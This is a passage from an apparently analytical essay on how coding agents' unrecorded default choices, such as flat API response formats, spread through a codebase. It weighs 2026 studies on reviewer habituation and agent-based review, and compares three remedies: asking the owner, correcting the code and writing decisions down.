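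Reviewers who see a lot of agents' work may also become less critical. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience with agents' pull requests, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they put 22 percent less effort into comments on particular lines. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up analysis that controlled for date, found the same rise in approval in only 65 percent of reviewers. Some reviewers may have approved more because they had learned which tasks to give an agent.

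Agarwal and colleagues think this result conflicts with their own, because one suggests that oversight is weakening and the other that it is catching up. But the results could both be true, since one measures how many pull requests get any review and the other measures how closely experienced reviewers look at them.

Other studies also have mixed results. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. But *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual check of 364 merged pull requests by agents, in which 79 percent showed no exchange of feedback and no changes by a reviewer. Reviewers had intervened in 29 of the 49 pull requests by Copilot but only 1 of the 167 by Codex.

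These numbers measure reviews, comments and approvals, not whether anyone noticed an arbitrary choice. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier research in which reviewers of agents' pull requests raised concerns about documentation, refactoring, coding style, testing and security. A reviewer could check all of these without asking who had picked the response format.

### Whether agents should do the reviewing

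Monperrus argues that agents should replace human reviewers for most changes because they can now serve every goal of review faster and more cheaply. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on review, and a change often waits more than a day for useful comments. An agent can start immediately and read the full files, the tests and the history, not just the diff.

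He also thinks that having people approve the code agents write is a dead end. People can't keep up with the volume, so they start to approve whatever looks right and passes the tests. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and code for which a named person is legally responsible.

This position paper presents no new data, and much of its evidence comes from benchmarks in which agents repair software until it passes tests. The results on habituation give some support to its claim about human approval. Its case is also fairly strong for defects. For instance, the agents tested by Sun and colleagues usually recognised the flaws they had copied once they were asked for a review.

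Even a more capable agent won't find an owner's preference that isn't in the code, the tests or the history. Monperrus suggests requiring several independent agents to agree, but agents that share a default, as the four that Zhu and colleagues tested did, could all accept flat objects regardless of what the owner prefers.

Monperrus considers the objection that only people can judge whether a change fits a system's overall design. He replies that such questions belong in design documents and decision records, because reviewers who read individual changes mostly comment on surface defects and style. This is persuasive for the API, because carefully inspecting the thirtieth flat endpoint would not make a person more likely to discover that nobody had chosen the format.

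He also makes an exception for changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. Preferences fall under this exception, but an agent has to recognise that it applies, and nothing in another flat endpoint shows that anything is missing. A reviewing agent could help by comparing the code with the request and listing the important choices for which it finds no recorded decision. It could do this without knowing the owner's preference, and she could read a short list instead of thirty diffs.

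### Asking before there are copies

The earliest place to interrupt the loop is between steps 1 and 2, after the task has left a choice open and before the agent takes its default. At that point there are no copies to change. Asking the owner takes up their attention, so the agent has to decide which choices are worth asking about.

A simple rule is to ask when

*p* × *c* × *n* > *q*

where *p* is the probability that the owner would choose differently, *c* is the cost of changing one copy later, *n* is the number of copies likely to exist by the time anyone notices, and *q* is the cost of asking.

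Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* is 0.2, changing one copy takes five minutes and asking a question takes three. If the choice affects a single function, the expected saving from asking is 0.2 × 5 × 1 = 1 minute, less than the question takes, so the agent should just pick something. If thirty endpoints will copy the choice, the expected saving is 0.2 × 5 × 30 = 30 minutes, even without counting the work on the phone app. The two choices may look equally small in the first file, so an agent that counts only the existing copies will ask too rarely.

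The wording of the question matters too. "Do you want a `data` wrapper?" doesn't help an owner who doesn't know what a wrapper is. The agent could instead ask whether an app might ever need extra information along with a list, such as the total number of tasks. She can answer that from what she knows about her business.

The owner may not have an answer yet, though. She might not have thought of a phone app when the first run began. In that case the agent can use its default, record that the choice is still open, and leave a later run to ask again when there is a reason to. The third run had a reason, because she wanted page totals and a wrapper would have suited them.

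Vercel's *Making Turborepo 96% faster with agents, sandboxes, and humans*, a March 2026 post, shows that a person can make choices before the agent writes code and still work quickly. Its writer, Anthony Shew, wanted to speed up Turborepo, a tool that schedules tasks in large software projects. He first gave eight agents short, open-ended prompts and left them to work overnight. Three produced usable results, but one of those sped up a different part of the program from the one he had in mind. He conceded that his prompts hadn't specified which part he meant.

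Shew then switched to having an agent measure the program and propose improvements. He decided which were worth pursuing, and the agent implemented those. This produced more than 20 pull requests in four days. But Shew is an expert and could measure whether each change made the program faster. The API's owner has no such test for a response format, so she depends more on how well the agent explains the options.

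The owner's answer helps later runs only if it is recorded in the project, either in code or in writing. If she asks for wrappers and the first endpoint has one, later agents can copy it. But in existing projects, agents sometimes left out the wrapper even when all the nearby code had it, so it would be safer for the agent to write her answer down as well.

### Correcting the code that agents copy

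Once copies exist, the owner can still change what later runs find at step 4. In Shew's account, the agent copied a sloppy pattern from the existing code, but after he corrected one instance, it followed the correction. In later conversations, with no memory of the earlier ones, it saw the improved code and stopped reproducing the old pattern.

The experiment by Zhu and colleagues is less encouraging. Agents hardly ever used a wrapper until all three task files had one. They then used one in 47 of 60 runs, while the project files were still flat.

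There are several ways to reconcile the two. After fixing a problem, Shew would ask the agent whether it saw other places to improve in the same way, and it would find more. The repository may therefore have contained many corrected examples by the time a new conversation began. Within a single conversation, the agent could also read what he had said about the problem, which an agent in a later run can't do.

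His corrections also had a visible benefit, since they made the program faster. An agent has a reason to copy a fast version instead of a slow one, but no similar reason to prefer a flat object to a wrapped one, since both work. Finally, his account is one engineer's impression on a company blog, with no counts of how often the agent followed a correction. It is good evidence that corrected code can influence later sessions, but it doesn't show that one corrected example is enough.

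This approach takes the owner more work with every copy, and the phone app has to change along with the endpoints. Correcting the code also leaves no explanation of why the new format is better, so a later agent may still misjudge when to use it.

### Writing the decision down

The third option is a written decision that states its priority over existing code. An agent still reads the flat endpoints at step 4, but the decision tells it not to treat them as the owner's preference at step 5. The record from the API example needs only two more lines for this purpose:

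```
choice:      new endpoints return objects inside a data wrapper
priority:    this overrides the format of existing endpoints
written by:  agent, fourth run
decided by:  owner, in her request of 12 October
reason:      the phone app needs the total next to the tasks
reconsider:  if no app needs page totals any more
```

The record belongs in the instruction file. The written rules that worked so well in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues all included a line stating their priority, so the experiment doesn't show how well a rule would work without one. It makes sense to include this line because adding it takes little effort.

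The main drawback is that somebody has to make the decision and keep it up to date. The rule also applies only to new endpoints. Until the owner converts the old ones, her phone app has to handle two formats, which may be worse than using either one throughout.

### Rules that come from review comments

A team could collect such decisions during review. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a system that Aggarwal and Ghalaty used on a platform of more than 35 connected services. An agent writes code and goes through a checklist, then a human reviewer comments on the result. If the team accepts a comment and the same mistake could happen elsewhere, an engineer adds a rule to the instruction file, which all later sessions load.

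Each rule has a scope, a reason, a date and a field called "Traced To", which identifies the review comment or other event behind it. One rule requires developers to add every new internal connection to a security list, and traces back to a reviewer who noticed a missing entry. A later reader can find out why the rule exists, which isn't possible with a bare statement like "this project uses flat responses".

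Over four weeks and 11 recorded sessions, the file grew from 5 to 18 general rules, along with more specific coding standards. Aggarwal and Ghalaty tracked nine types of error after adding a rule against each. They counted each later session as one opportunity per rule for the error to return, and no error returned in 74 opportunities.

The study had no comparison group without the rules, and the researchers say the result doesn't prove a cause. Some of these errors might have been rare anyway. One was a mistake in combining three logical conditions, which an agent could easily avoid for ten sessions by chance, or because those sessions never called for such code. Most of the nine were also plain mistakes, so the result provides little evidence about preferences.

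Only 7 of the 18 rules came from human reviewers, although Aggarwal and Ghalaty write that the rules come exclusively from accepted review outcomes. Automated reviewers supplied 4, errors in the running software led to 3, and the other 4 were "self-discovered" through what the paper calls proactive analysis. Self-discovery could be a problem for preferences, because an agent that analyses the API on its own initiative will find flat responses.

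Even a strict requirement that each rule link to a comment someone accepted could preserve an agent's default. Suppose a colleague of the owner writes an endpoint that wraps its response, and a reviewer comments, "We return flat objects here". The colleague accepts the comment and adds a rule that links to it, but the reviewer was only describing what agents had written. To be useful, the link has to lead to someone who decided between the options, or at least to a reason other than "the rest of the code does this".

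The system also depends on somebody noticing a problem. If the reviewer doesn't comment on the first flat endpoint, the team has no comment to turn into a rule.

Another risk is that rules pile up. Aggarwal and Ghalaty state as a principle that the team adds and refines rules but doesn't remove them. The files are still short, at about 4,800 words, but Aggarwal and Ghalaty don't test what happens as the collection grows. Two rules have already conflicted. One required programmers to close every resource of a certain kind after use, and the other prohibited closing connections that the framework manages itself. The team resolved this by checking how the framework works and narrowing the first rule. Two conflicting preferences would be harder to resolve, because there may be no fact to check.

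A rule can also remain after its reason no longer applies. If the owner drops the phone app next year, a rule in favour of wrappers may lead agents to add them when no program needs them. The rule's date and reason help a reader notice this, but only if someone checks. The system already dates its background documents and flags old ones, and a team could treat rules the same way. A condition for retiring the rule, such as "if no app needs page totals any more", is more precise than an expiry date, because a preference doesn't become wrong just by getting old.

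### The API with thirty endpoints

Suppose nobody intervenes until the API has thirty flat endpoints.

| Intervention | With one endpoint | With thirty flat endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the owner | one question and at most one file to change | still reveals what she wants, but changes nothing until someone acts on the answer |
| Correcting the code | one file | thirty files and every program that reads them, and correcting only a few may have no effect |
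| Writing the decision down | a few lines | the same few lines, which affect new endpoints but leave the old ones flat |

Only writing down the decision takes about the same effort at both stages. A written decision probably still works with thirty files, since agents followed the rules tested by Zhu and colleagues even when all the existing code contradicted them. But the API in that test had only six endpoint files, and nobody appears to have measured whether the effect is weaker with thirty.

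If the owner wants to convert the whole API, she should write the rule before she starts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the API has 30 flat endpoints and she converts five a week while agents add two new ones. Without a rule, the new endpoints are also flat, so the number of flat endpoints falls by only three a week and the conversion takes ten weeks. If agents follow a rule from the first day, it takes six weeks.

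The agent should still ask her at this stage, but the question is now whether wrappers are worth the work of converting thirty endpoints and updating the phone app, rather than which format she would have chosen for an empty project. She might reasonably decide to keep the flat format and send the page totals in a header. If the agent writes that decision down and a later run keeps a response flat "in line with your convention", that description will be accurate.
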